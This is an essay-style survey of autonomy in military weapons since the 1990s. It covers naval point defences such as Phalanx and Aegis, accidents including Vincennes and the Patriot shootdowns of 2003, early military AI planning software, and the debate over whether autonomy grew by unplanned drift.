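# Military AI and autonomous weapons in the United Kingdom and other major militaries since the 1990s: the record on autonomy creep

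## Automatic, automated and autonomous weapons, and what autonomy creep would mean

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though some governments reject that definition. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, Watts thought they were unlikely ever to agree on a universal definition, because each party favours the wording that suits its interests.

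Weapons that steer themselves onto a target date from the Second World War, and for decades warships have carried guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without anyone pulling a trigger. Since the 1990s, the armed forces of the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and other states have used machines for more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. Autonomy creep is the claim that this happened through small steps, each defended as minor, without a decision on the overall change. Testing the claim requires care in defining what counts as a step and identifying who took it.

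### One attack, step by step

In any attack, a person or a machine has to detect an object, identify it, track it, select it as a target, approve the attack, fire, and assess the result. Selecting and attacking the target are the critical functions, as distinct from flying, navigating or sensing. The political scientists Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, also count identification, tracking and prioritisation as critical.

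When a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see, the pilot and machines already share the work. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the process. Radar detects and tracks the other aircraft, and a computer identifies it. The pilot has no image of the target, only the computer's data on its altitude, airspeed and response, if any, to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The pilot uses this data to decide to attack, then launches a missile. Some missiles lock on before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seeker (the sensor and software that detect a target and steer towards it) and home in on whatever fits their parameters. Nobody can recall these missiles. The pilot relies on tactics to avoid hitting the wrong aircraft, launching so that only the intended one should be in the seeker's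 field of view when it switches on.

So the machines did the detecting, the tracking, nearly all the identifying and the final steering, while the pilot still handled selection and approval. Machines can do most of the remaining tasks too. Automatic ship defences select targets and fire. Bode and Huelss (2018) note in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that Israel Aerospace Industries has advertised battle damage assessment as a function of its Harop munition, though this is the manufacturer's description and doesn't prove that the function works.

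Approval differs from the rest because a machine does not really perform it. Designers provide for a person's consent, weaken it or leave it out. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control, as Bode and Huelss summarise it, runs from a person who deliberates about a specific target, through a person who picks from a list that a program suggests, to a program that picks the target and gives the person a limited time to veto it. The middle of that scale requires no new weapon, because a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets, weapons or plans for a person to approve, can run in a headquarters far from any missile. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) treats unarmed targeting software as raising many of the same ethical issues as armed systems.

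### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in relation to a "loop". Paul Scharre explained the terms to UN delegates in remarks published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as CNAS (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine acts, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene after activation. A weapon may have more than one of these modes, so the labels describe how it is operating more than the weapon itself.

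The distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop" also reveals less about human control than it seems to. A supervisor "on the loop" of a missile defence system has seconds to react, and Scharre and Horowitz concede that such a supervisor may be able only to shut the system down after a wrongful engagement, not prevent it. A person "in the loop" may approve an action without understanding it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking automation bias, and added complexity makes checking harder. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says the human in the loop may be a false comfort, because that person may lack the necessary awareness of the situation when deciding. She adds that much of this depends on designers, who decide early on what an operator will be able to see and question.

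The word "activate" can also mislead, because a person activates every weapon, including a landmine. The important question is whether that person has chosen the target. In Line of Defence (2021), Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the worry that the environment triggers the weapon and the user "does not know or choose the specific target".

Scharre and Horowitz give figures for two anti-radar weapons that illustrate the difference. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its crew must know of a particular radar before firing, or the missile is wasted. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target. It flies at 185 kilometres an hour and has a range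 of 500 kilometres, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours, and its crew can launch it with no particular radar in mind. The Harpy's longer flight time and larger search area change what the person launching it decides, even if its sensor is no more sophisticated than the HARM's.

Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon as autonomous if it is intended to attack targets that no human has specifically decided to attack. The test is sensible, but it depends on how people intend to use the weapon. A missile that locks on after launch doesn't count as autonomous if its crew follows a procedure, but the same missile would count if a crew fired it into a busy sky hoping it would find a target. The political theorist Heather Roff goes further in her criticism, calling the American version of this distinction "a distinction without difference". Scharre and Horowitz reply that if every homing missile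 "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed for some seventy years and there is little to argue about.

### Rules, signatures and learned patterns

A weapon's software can recognise a target in roughly three ways, including fixed rules and signature matching. With fixed rules, engineers set conditions, such as an object closing on the ship above a certain speed and within a certain range, and the system responds when a reading meets them. Signature matching compares sensor data with a stored pattern, such as a radar's pulse, an engine's heat or a propeller's noise. Militaries have had automatic target recognition of this general sort since the 1970s, according to a SIPRI study summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017).

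Developers build a trained classifier differently, without writing the criterion themselves. They collect many labelled examples, such as images with and without a tank, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The resulting pattern usually works, but nobody can read it as a list of conditions. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that with some forms of machine learning it may be impossible to understand fully how the system reached an output, and that reliability depends on how representative and complete the training data are. Parr warns in *An Introduction to Automation and Artificial Intelligence* that automated systems can behave unexpectedly where training data are sparse, and that battlefields are far less predictable than the roads and warehouses where civilian automation developed. In 2017 SIPRI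 still considered machine learning in weapons experimental, for much the same reason.

Written rules are more predictable than learned ones, but they can still behave unpredictably. Bode and Huelss cite an older observation that teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member knows in full, and whose parts can interact in ways nobody tested.

### The thermostat, the mine and the torpedo

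People often treat "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" as a scale, from simple mechanical responses through more complex rule-based systems to systems that learn or direct themselves. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, argues that this scale measures only the machine's complexity, which is independent of two other things: its relationship to a human controller and the task it performs.

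A device can become more complex while its task and the human role stay the same. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable one is automated, and one that learns the household's habits might be called autonomous, but all three switch the heating on and off unsupervised in an empty house.

A contact mine is about as complex as a mechanical thermostat, and it can sink a ship without a human in the loop. It would count as an autonomous weapon if the only test were whether a human is absent at the moment of attack, but Scharre and Horowitz exclude mines because they are predictable and stay in place. Whoever lays a mine does not know which ship will set it off, but knows where that will happen.

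Germany's Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It was much more sophisticated than a mine, but humans had more control over what it attacked, because a submarine crew found an enemy ship before firing at it.

The encapsulated torpedo mine changes the ranking again. It waits under water until a passing ship triggers it, then releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. The torpedo homes on the same principle as the Wren, but no crew has picked a ship, and unlike an ordinary mine, the weapon moves. Scharre and Horowitz class it as autonomous, along with loitering munitions, but neither its sensor nor its software accounts for that classification. No single technical property, whether learning, complexity, a seeker or the lack of a supervisor, sorts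 these weapons the way most people would want.

An automated weapon responds to sensor input according to fixed rules, and whether it differs in kind from an autonomous one is disputed. A government can define "autonomous" so narrowly that none of its weapons qualify, while a campaign group can define it broadly enough to include a missile that entered service decades ago. A yearly count of "autonomous weapons" would therefore reflect the definition used as much as the weapons themselves.

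### Measuring creep

The claim of autonomy creep is that machine control over force grew, and that nobody decided how much control machines would have in total. Evidence of growth does not show that nobody decided on the total, but much writing on the subject treats it as if it did.

Campaigners' accounts of autonomy creep tend to emphasise the movement towards greater autonomy more than the idea that it is involuntary. *Slippery Slope* (2021), published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists weapons that it says show the arms industry working towards more autonomy, and warns that loitering munitions risk becoming lethal autonomous weapons. The industry's work is deliberate, though the governments that buy from it might be drifting. Britain's own Ministry of Defence raised the possibility of drift in a 2011 doctrine note, quoted by Bode and Huelss, which asked whether technology was already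 carrying everyone on "an incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality".

For the growth itself, five measures are more useful than any label.

| Measure | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Functions delegated | Steering towards a target that a person picked | Every step from detection to firing |
| Kinds of target | Incoming missiles | Vehicles, and then people |
| Area and time covered after activation | Seconds, within a seeker's field of view | Hours, over many kilometres |
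| What the human must do | Approve each attack | Nothing after activation |
| Target criteria | Engineers wrote them | A program learned them from examples |

Target type is on the list because an incoming missile is almost never civilian, whereas a truck may be and a person often is. The measure of area and time comes from the HARM and the Harpy. Outside observers have reported changes in several of these measures. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), from Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, found recent increases in how long and over how wide an area systems can operate, in the types of target that users can program, in the number of systems that can work together, and in the tasks that need no human. The number of systems matters mainly because of its effect on the fourth measure, since one operator with twenty drones cannot give each the attention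 that a single drone would get.

The measures can also move in opposite directions, so a single score would mislead. Precision guidance gave machines control over a weapon's final steering, which gunners and bomb-aimers never fully had. Scharre and Horowitz argue that it increased human control, because forces could now hit a chosen building where their predecessors had bombed whole cities. Their point about outcomes is fair, and it means that more automation is not by itself creep. Growth in automation counts most when it reaches the critical functions and several measures rise together.

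### Drift, choice or continuity

Suppose the measures did rise. Three explanations are on offer, and they lead one to expect different things in the record.

Bode and Huelss give the fullest account of unplanned drift. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour. Scholars of international relations had mostly studied norms that came out of public argument, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bode and Huelss contend that norms also come out of practice, the patterned ways in which people develop, test and operate weapons. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and belong to law and public debate, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation: efficiency, discipline, survival and beating the enemy.

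A force adopts a procedure because it is useful, and the procedure becomes routine and then the ordinary standard of competent work. Bode observes in HCSS (2025), a publication of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, that a sufficient level of human control has become a recognised principle across international initiatives, but the word "sufficient" gives little guidance on any particular weapon. By the time diplomats try to define meaningful human control, the standard under which a person understands and can limit each use of force, operators have already shown in daily work what passes for it. BISA (2021), an abstract for that year's British International Studies Association conference, applies the idea to air defence, where decades of operation are supposed to have produced a "silent norm" of human control that nobody debated. Watts describes what such a norm might mean for operators,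 who move from active controller to passive supervisor and sometimes lose any working grasp of how the system picks its targets.

If autonomy creep has occurred, the record should contain many upgrades but few identifiable decisions to increase autonomy, and policy should lag behind equipment. Official wording about human control would stay much the same while the operator's job shrank, and officials would cite existing systems as proof that the next one is unremarkable.

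The theory has weaknesses. The 2018 article sketches a research programme more than it reports results, and its main illustration is the American campaign of drone strikes, in which people flew the aircraft and fired the weapons. The strikes were not hidden from the public either. Bode and Huelss cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. The strikes were already routine by then, so voters had not quite decided on the practice, but they had not been bypassed either. Bode and Huelss (2017) borrow another precedent from Herbert Lin, the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined agreed rules. Governments ordered that warfare, so it is an example of practice overriding a norm but not of drift.

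The second explanation is that armed forces deliberately choose autonomy to meet military needs. Bode and Huelss list most of these needs: machines process more data than people can, a radio link to a human operator is slow and open to interference, soldiers are expensive in the long run, and no force wants to fall behind a rival. Watts reads British policy as based on the assumption that Britain will have to respond in kind if adversaries build increasingly autonomous weapons. If this explanation is right, there should be dated decisions with budgets and stated reasons. Autonomy should appear first where people are too slow or too easily cut off, and should be absent where a human can do the job in time. When the need passes, forces should delegate less to machines again.

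Drift can be hard to distinguish from choice. A ministry can deliberately approve each of ten weapons without ever considering them together, and rivals responding to each other can reach an outcome neither would have chosen. The level at which decisions were made therefore matters. Autonomy creep can occur even when every procurement was approved, but a change is not creep if a cabinet, a parliament or a defence secretary considered the overall direction and explicitly accepted it.

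The remaining explanation is continuity, the view that there has been little change to explain. Scharre and Horowitz hold that weapons which use autonomy to hit targets chosen by a person raise no substantively new issues and continue a practice that began with the Wren torpedo. Watts reports that the United States told a UN expert group in 2020 that states had used autonomous functions in weapons for decades. If continuity is right, new systems should score about the same as old ones on area, target type and human role, and improve mostly in accuracy. Scharre and Horowitz do not extend the argument to weapons that search wide areas by themselves, which they regard as a real break, so even the best case for continuity covers only part of the field. The American statement is also weak evidence for any explanation. Continuity would lead officials to cite decades of practice, but Bode and Huelss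 would expect the same from officials whose standards had followed their equipment.

### What would count against creep

The claim of autonomy creep is useful only if some evidence could count against it, and that evidence should be specified in advance. Cancelled and retired systems are the obvious candidates. The United States developed two loitering weapons, Tacit Rainbow against radars and LOCAAS against tanks, and deployed neither. It had a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. Britain cancelled its Fire Shadow munition at a reported loss of £95 million. Bode and Huelss acknowledge such cases, citing cancelled American programmes and one analyst's finding that they reflected "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Armed forces are built around control, and some procedural norms discourage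 giving it up.

The reason for cancelling a weapon matters, however. Concerns about technical reliability had already stopped a planned deployment of Fire Shadow to Afghanistan, and a force that drops a weapon because it does not work has shown no reluctance about autonomy. It would be much stronger evidence against autonomy creep if a force cancelled a weapon so that people kept the choice of target, restored human approval after an accident, or narrowed the area in which a system may search. Long periods without change also count. If automatic defences fired only at missiles and aircraft for thirty years, although they could technically have fired at people, then something limited their use.

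Autonomy creep is hard to observe from outside. Watts, who helped to compile catalogues of air defences and loitering munitions from open sources, says that such sources generally cannot establish whether a given system is an autonomous weapon, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. Sources on one South Korean sentry gun disagree about whether it can fire without a person's permission. This skews the record, because a cancelled missile appears in a ministry's annual accounts, while a change of settings that removes or restores the need for an operator's consent may never become public.

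## The 1990s: automatic ship and missile defences, and planning software

By 1990 several navies had guns that could carry out every step of an attack without an operator taking part. Navies accepted them mainly because anti-ship missiles were fast and hard to detect early.

### Fifty seconds

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The maximum distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect it is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's height and the missile's height, both in metres. For a radar 15 metres up and a missile at 3 metres, that is about 23 kilometres. Reflections from the waves often delay detection. If the ship detects the missile at 15 kilometres and it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives in 50 seconds.

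The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's own missile flies at 600 metres a second and is meant to intercept the attacker 5 kilometres away. The missile takes about 8 seconds to get there, during which the attacker covers 2.5 kilometres, so the ship has to launch when the attacker is 7.5 kilometres away. That leaves 25 seconds to establish that the contact is real, judge it hostile, point a tracking radar at it and choose a launcher. If the first shot misses and the ship fires again at once, the second missile reaches the attacker at about 3.3 kilometres. A gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres can engage only in the last five seconds.

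Still, a person can press a button within 25 seconds. Speed is a very strong reason to automate aiming, since nobody could correct a gun by hand in five seconds. It is a weaker reason to automate approval, at least against one subsonic missile that the crew spots in good time. It becomes stronger when missiles arrive together or fly faster. At 700 metres a second, the 50 seconds becomes 21. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, Wing Commander Edwards gives the extreme case of an uncrewed aircraft attacked by supersonic missiles. It would have to react in milliseconds, while remote control commonly adds a delay of one to five seconds. Where decisions must be that fast, he expects people to oversee a system by setting its parameters beforehand.

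### Phalanx and Goalkeeper

Phalanx is an American 20-millimetre Gatling gun mounted together with its own two radars. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the US Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and production began in 1978.

The search radar sweeps the area and passes each contact to a computer, which checks it against fixed conditions: whether it is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship. The computer drops contacts that fail, turns the track radar onto the most threatening of the rest, points the gun and opens fire when the target comes within range. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer keeps moving the gun to close the gap between them. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. *Weapons and Sensors*, a paper Commander Raby gave to a Royal Navy engineering conference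 in 1989, explains that it removes the need to predict where the target will be. When the radar shows that the target is no longer a threat, the gun stops and the search resumes.

Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 250 in the last five seconds of a missile's approach. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about half a minute. The gun can operate without the ship's other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which also notes a manual override. Phalanx has no equipment for querying a contact to check whether it is friendly, so the crew has to know this. Operators decide when to switch on the automatic mode, monitor the gun and stop it if they have time.

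Goalkeeper, from the Dutch firm Signaal, is a heavier 30-millimetre gun that runs through much the same cycle and then turns to the next most dangerous target.

Sources use different labels for these guns. General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) advertises "completely autonomous" searching, engagement and kill assessment. The Royal Navy (2023) called its own Phalanxes automated guns when it announced an £18 million contract to maintain and upgrade them.

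### Britain buys a gun that fires by itself

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield with a French sea-skimming Exocet missile, killing 20 of the crew. *Omand record of conversation*, by the defence secretary's private secretary, records the decision to bring forward the new carrier HMS Illustrious and to buy Phalanx guns. In the Ministry of Defence's *Controller of the Navy minute for Trenchard*, the admiral responsible for equipment stressed the importance of fitting the guns to the carrier, which he expected to be available by August.

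On 29 June 1982 a minister said that Illustrious had a "close-in rapid fire gun system", according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. In December the government put the cost of Phalanx for HMS Invincible at about £7 million and said that ministers had not yet chosen a system for other ships (Hansard 1982). By March 1987 Goalkeeper was about to enter service (Hansard 1987).

This purchase has a date, a price and named decision-makers, which fits deliberate choice much better than drift. However, the two answers given to Parliament in 1982 deal with protection and cost. Neither mentions that the gun can open fire without an order, so that buying it also meant delegating the decision to fire. Two short replies are weak evidence of what ministers discussed in private.

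The Royal Navy bought fifteen Goalkeepers after the war and was selling them by 2012 because it was retiring the ships that carried them, according to StrategyPage's *King Of The CIWS* (2012). Mönch's *Alternative GOALKEEPER Now Out of UK Service* cites a ministry statement that only Invincible and Illustrious ever carried the gun. That is hard to reconcile with a purchase of fifteen, and several frigates and assault ships had it too. The ministry chose Phalanx for its next carriers to keep one type of gun across the fleet, so the loss of Goalkeeper doesn't count as a retreat from autonomy.

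Before Britain adopted Phalanx, its short-range Sea Wolf missile already had an automatic mode. U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapons Systems* (1977) describes surveillance radars and an electronic identification system that picked out hostile contacts, and a Ferranti computer that ranked them by threat, assigned a tracking radar to the most important one and sent instructions to the launcher. According to Wikipedia's *Sea Wolf missile*, in the standard mode the system engages targets automatically unless the missile director in the operations room overrides it.

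Sea Wolf's record in the Falklands was mixed. Seaforces Online's *Sea Wolf SAM missile* recounts that on 12 May 1982 HMS Brilliant shot down two Argentine Skyhawks and caused a third to crash, but the system then failed as a second wave attacked and damaged HMS Glasgow. On 25 May the tracking system on HMS Broadsword locked up, and the crew could not reset it before the attacking aircraft dropped their bombs. In both cases the weapon did not fire when it was needed, and a human supervisor could do little about it in the seconds available. Debates about automatic weapons concentrate on the opposite problem, machines that fire when they should not.

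Aegis, the American system that links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles, gives the crew more choice. Scharre, who later visited the US Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four modes. In manual mode, people direct the engagement. Two intermediate modes, semi-automatic and "Auto SM", automate more of the work but leave the decision to fire with a person. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires on anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. The crew writes these conditions as "doctrine statements", which can specify a target's speed, height, range and direction. The captain judges what to shoot when the statement is written and when deciding to activate it, which may be long before any target appears.

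### Three accidents

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain approved the launch, so a human was in the loop throughout. The errors were human, but the design of the displays made them easier to make. The displays gave altitude as a number, so an operator under stress had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

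Automation played a larger part in the accident of 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. Two or three miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Jarrett had left their Phalanx gun in automatic mode with the Missouri in its line of fire. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri without killing anyone. Phalanx had no means of detecting the ship or identifying it as friendly.

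On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed the gunnery officer, who mistakenly gave the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Both the aircraft and the target met the gun's conditions for engagement, and after the order the gun selected between them automatically.

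Both Phalanxes worked roughly as designed. Each crew misjudged what else nearby would meet the gun's criteria for a target, a mistake operators can make even when the machine is perfectly reliable. Blaming the operators is accurate but incomplete, because the designers had left recognising friendly forces entirely to them.

There is no public sign that either navy gave up automatic firing after its accident, and the maker still advertises the function.

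### What the armed forces called AI

None of these weapons needed what researchers then called artificial intelligence. In defence laboratories around 1990, the term usually meant knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply rules and facts engineers have written down, often after interviewing experts. Militaries mainly used these systems to plan and to make sense of information.

The best-known American example is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. When American forces began to gather in Saudi Arabia in 1990, Ted Kral of the company BBN proposed software to help people plan the movement of equipment and troops from Europe, according to Hedberg (2002). Such a plan lists units, cargo, ports and dates. DART had no part in choosing targets; it helped planners check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time, and revise the plan if not. Developers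 built a working prototype in eight weeks, and the US military's transport command received it at the start of Operation Desert Storm in 1991, according to Wikipedia's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*.

Enthusiasts often repeat that DART repaid thirty years of spending on AI. Hedberg attributes the claim to Victor Reis, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and says DART recovered DARPA's own investment within a few months. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, traces the claim to a US Department of Commerce report of August 1994 and applies it to the larger sum of all US government investment in the field. Neither gives a calculation. Reis's agency paid for such research, and Tate was introducing a volume of results from the same programme, which had committed some $66 million by then. DART was evidently useful to people who had to move an army quickly, but the thirty-year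 claim comes from its sponsors, and outsiders cannot check it from these accounts.

British researchers were working closer to the weapons. *Towards knowledge-based naval command systems* (Byrne, Miles and Lakin, 1989) set out a programme at the Admiralty Research Establishment in Portsdown to apply knowledge-based methods to command at sea. The first task was data fusion, combining reports from different sensors into one picture. A radar might report an object's position while a receiver picked up a transmission from the same direction, and the software had to infer whether both came from one ship, what kind it was and whose side it was on. Moulding (1991) describes the design of a sea-going version. Separate sets of rules read from and wrote to a shared store of data, which programmers call a blackboard, so that rules could use one another's conclusions as evidence.

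The *SANDERLING Final Report* (1990), which three British companies wrote for the Admiralty Research Establishment, estimated when the software could take on each part of command.

| Function | What the software would do | Demonstration | Operational requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Identify ships and aircraft and their allegiance | 1991 | 1995 |
| Situation assessment | Infer their intentions and the threat they pose | 1995 | 1998 |
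| Resource allocation | Form a plan and commit resources to it | 2000 | 2003 |
| Battle planning | Prepare resources for later operations | 2003 | 2005 |

The naval systems were to be decision aids. Their designers expected about 100 sensor reports a second, and saw that some of the most critical decisions would therefore come too quickly for the software to produce good information. The same study covered defence against ballistic missiles, because the American Strategic Defence Initiative shared in the programme. For missile defence, with up to 80,000 objects in view and 400 seconds for the whole engagement, the researchers expected the system to work largely by itself, with users assessing its conclusions and sanctioning responses. Summarising the work in *SANDERLING Final Report*, Jenkins and Kennedy (1990) judged machine learning and neural networks relevant but not critical at that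 stage, so people would go on writing the criteria.

The higher functions came much later than their designers forecast in this timetable, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth advance of automation. Hansard (1990) records that the command system for the new Type 23 frigate, a more conventional project, was still in development in July 1990, with entry into service planned for the middle of the decade. When HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster tested two programs in 2021, one to flag threats and one to recommend responses, the Ministry of Defence presented it as the Royal Navy's first use of AI in an exercise at sea, according to UKAuthority's *Royal Navy uses AI in at-sea exercise*. Whether it was the first depends on whether the ministry counts rule-based programs as AI, since the establishment had planned sea trials of its own in the 1990s. Even so, the 2021 tests came long after 1998 and 2003,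 the dates by which the 1990 study had expected software for those jobs to be an operational requirement.

Raby thought the navy's own caution was partly to blame. He complained that commanders would let software make important decisions only if it was significantly better than a person, even though they accepted that people sometimes make fatal mistakes. Point defences such as Phalanx already applied "their own draconian criteria", and the navy tolerated a small risk of destroying something harmless because the alternative was being sunk. He wanted to extend that principle to the whole ship's command system. He made the proposal a year after the Vincennes disaster, which he cited as the kind of incident better command software should prevent.

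His proposal is a clear case of using an accepted automatic weapon to argue for wider automation, as the theory of creep predicts. He also made it under his own name, to people who could object. One officer's conference paper does not show that the navy adopted the idea, and his complaint is evidence that many officers resisted.

### The defensive exception

Raby's principle depends on the ship being in mortal danger. The broader case for tolerating automatic defences also rests on their firing at objects rather than people, under human supervision, and within a small area for a short time. These conditions reinforce one another at sea, where there are few bystanders and a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching its own ship cannot seek out targets elsewhere.

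"Defensive" is the weakest of these terms. Writing on the King's College London blog Defence-in-Depth, the ethicist David Whetham and the strategist Kenneth Payne point out that there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon. They expected autonomy to "creep in through defensive systems" whatever governments said, and then to spread. They recall that in 1982 Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British task force, held fire on an aircraft approaching on an intercept course, although his rules of engagement allowed him to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner. A machine would have had nothing to stop it firing once all its criteria were met. But the crew of the Vincennes could also have held fire and did not, so Woodward's decision alone overstates the case for human judgement.

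The restriction to objects was never complete, since Phalanx engages aircraft with people in them. A later version, Block 1B, widened the range of targets by adding an infrared camera for use against small boats and helicopters. The US Navy describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but calls the addition a "man-in-the-loop system", and the manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, says that operators can visually identify targets before engaging them. A boat at 40 knots needs more than a minute to cross the gun's effective range, and it may be carrying fishermen. The designers kept a person in the decision when there was time for one, as the explanation from military need predicts.

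The size of the area depends on the weapon. Phalanx covers a kilometre or two, though its bullets carry further, and some hit the Missouri. Aegis missiles reach tens of kilometres, a range that includes civilian air traffic in a busy strait. The American Patriot, a land-based system, posed the same problem and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The British ALARM missile and the Israeli Harpy also target objects, but they attack radars in enemy territory, so a weapon that targets objects is not necessarily defensive.

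Land forces had an even stronger reason to automate, because they had so little time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade that flies at 300 metres a second, fired from 100 metres away, reaches a tank in a third of a second. A person needs most of that time just to react to a signal. The Soviet Union fitted an automatic defence called Drozd to some tanks in the 1980s. Russian designers followed it in the 1990s with Arena, whose radar detects an incoming projectile and triggers a small charge that bursts in its path. Israel's Trophy, a similar system, made its first interception in combat near Gaza in 2011, and Britain chose it for the Challenger 3 tank in 2021. The crew can switch such a system on or off but cannot approve individual shots. The targets are still projectiles, and the system operates within a few dozen metres of the vehicle. However, soldiers and civilians may be standing in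 that area, and fragments can hit them even when the system has identified its target correctly.

Israel deployed Iron Dome in 2011 to protect towns from rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and the battery fires an interceptor if the rocket threatens people or something valuable. The prediction saves expensive interceptors, but it also gives the software a new function, which is to sort the attacks worth stopping from those to let through. The British study of 1990 had already listed impact prediction as a research topic for missile defence. According to most public descriptions, an operator makes the launch decision using the computer's forecast. In the Israeli towns closest to Gaza, the warning can be as short as 15 seconds.

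One of the five measures, the functions delegated to the machine, was already at the high end before the 1990s, because Phalanx could do everything from search to kill assessment. Engineers or crews still wrote all the target criteria. Automatic defence later spread from ships to vehicles and towns, but the kinds of target widened much less and were still mainly missiles, rockets and aircraft. The human role ranged from approving a launch to switching a system on, and it moved back towards approval with Phalanx Block 1B.

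## 2003: the Patriot shootdowns and the limits of human supervision

Patriot is an American land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. People were supervising the system both times. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide, far longer than operators have with a ship's Phalanx gun.

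### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery's radar follows objects in the air, and a computer in the control station treats each one as a "track". The computer compares the track with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, which home in on radars. It uses the object's speed, height, path and origin, and whether it is keeping to the routes set for friendly aircraft. The battery also sends an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The two operators in the control station see a symbol for the category the computer has assigned.

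*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that each category covers a range of possible flight profiles. If engineers set a narrow range, the computer may miss a missile that flies a little slower than expected. A broad range may include friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts also write that the algorithm "was trained on a data set", which sounds like machine learning, but the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown describes criteria that people had programmed into the computer.

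*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot launches a missile only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, says automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement short of halting it.

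The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's designers included it because it was available and a major war with the Soviet Union might require it. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Hawley and his colleagues found the mode's rules too "brittle" for that airspace, meaning they were unreliable in ambiguous cases. When the US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

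From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which give people too little time to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. By official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report cited by Bode and Watts put the figure below 9 per cent. One Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran after a Patriot computer had run continuously for so long that a timing error built up. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, specialists already had a correction but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

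The Army nevertheless came home confident. Hawley recalls warning in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, to no effect. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

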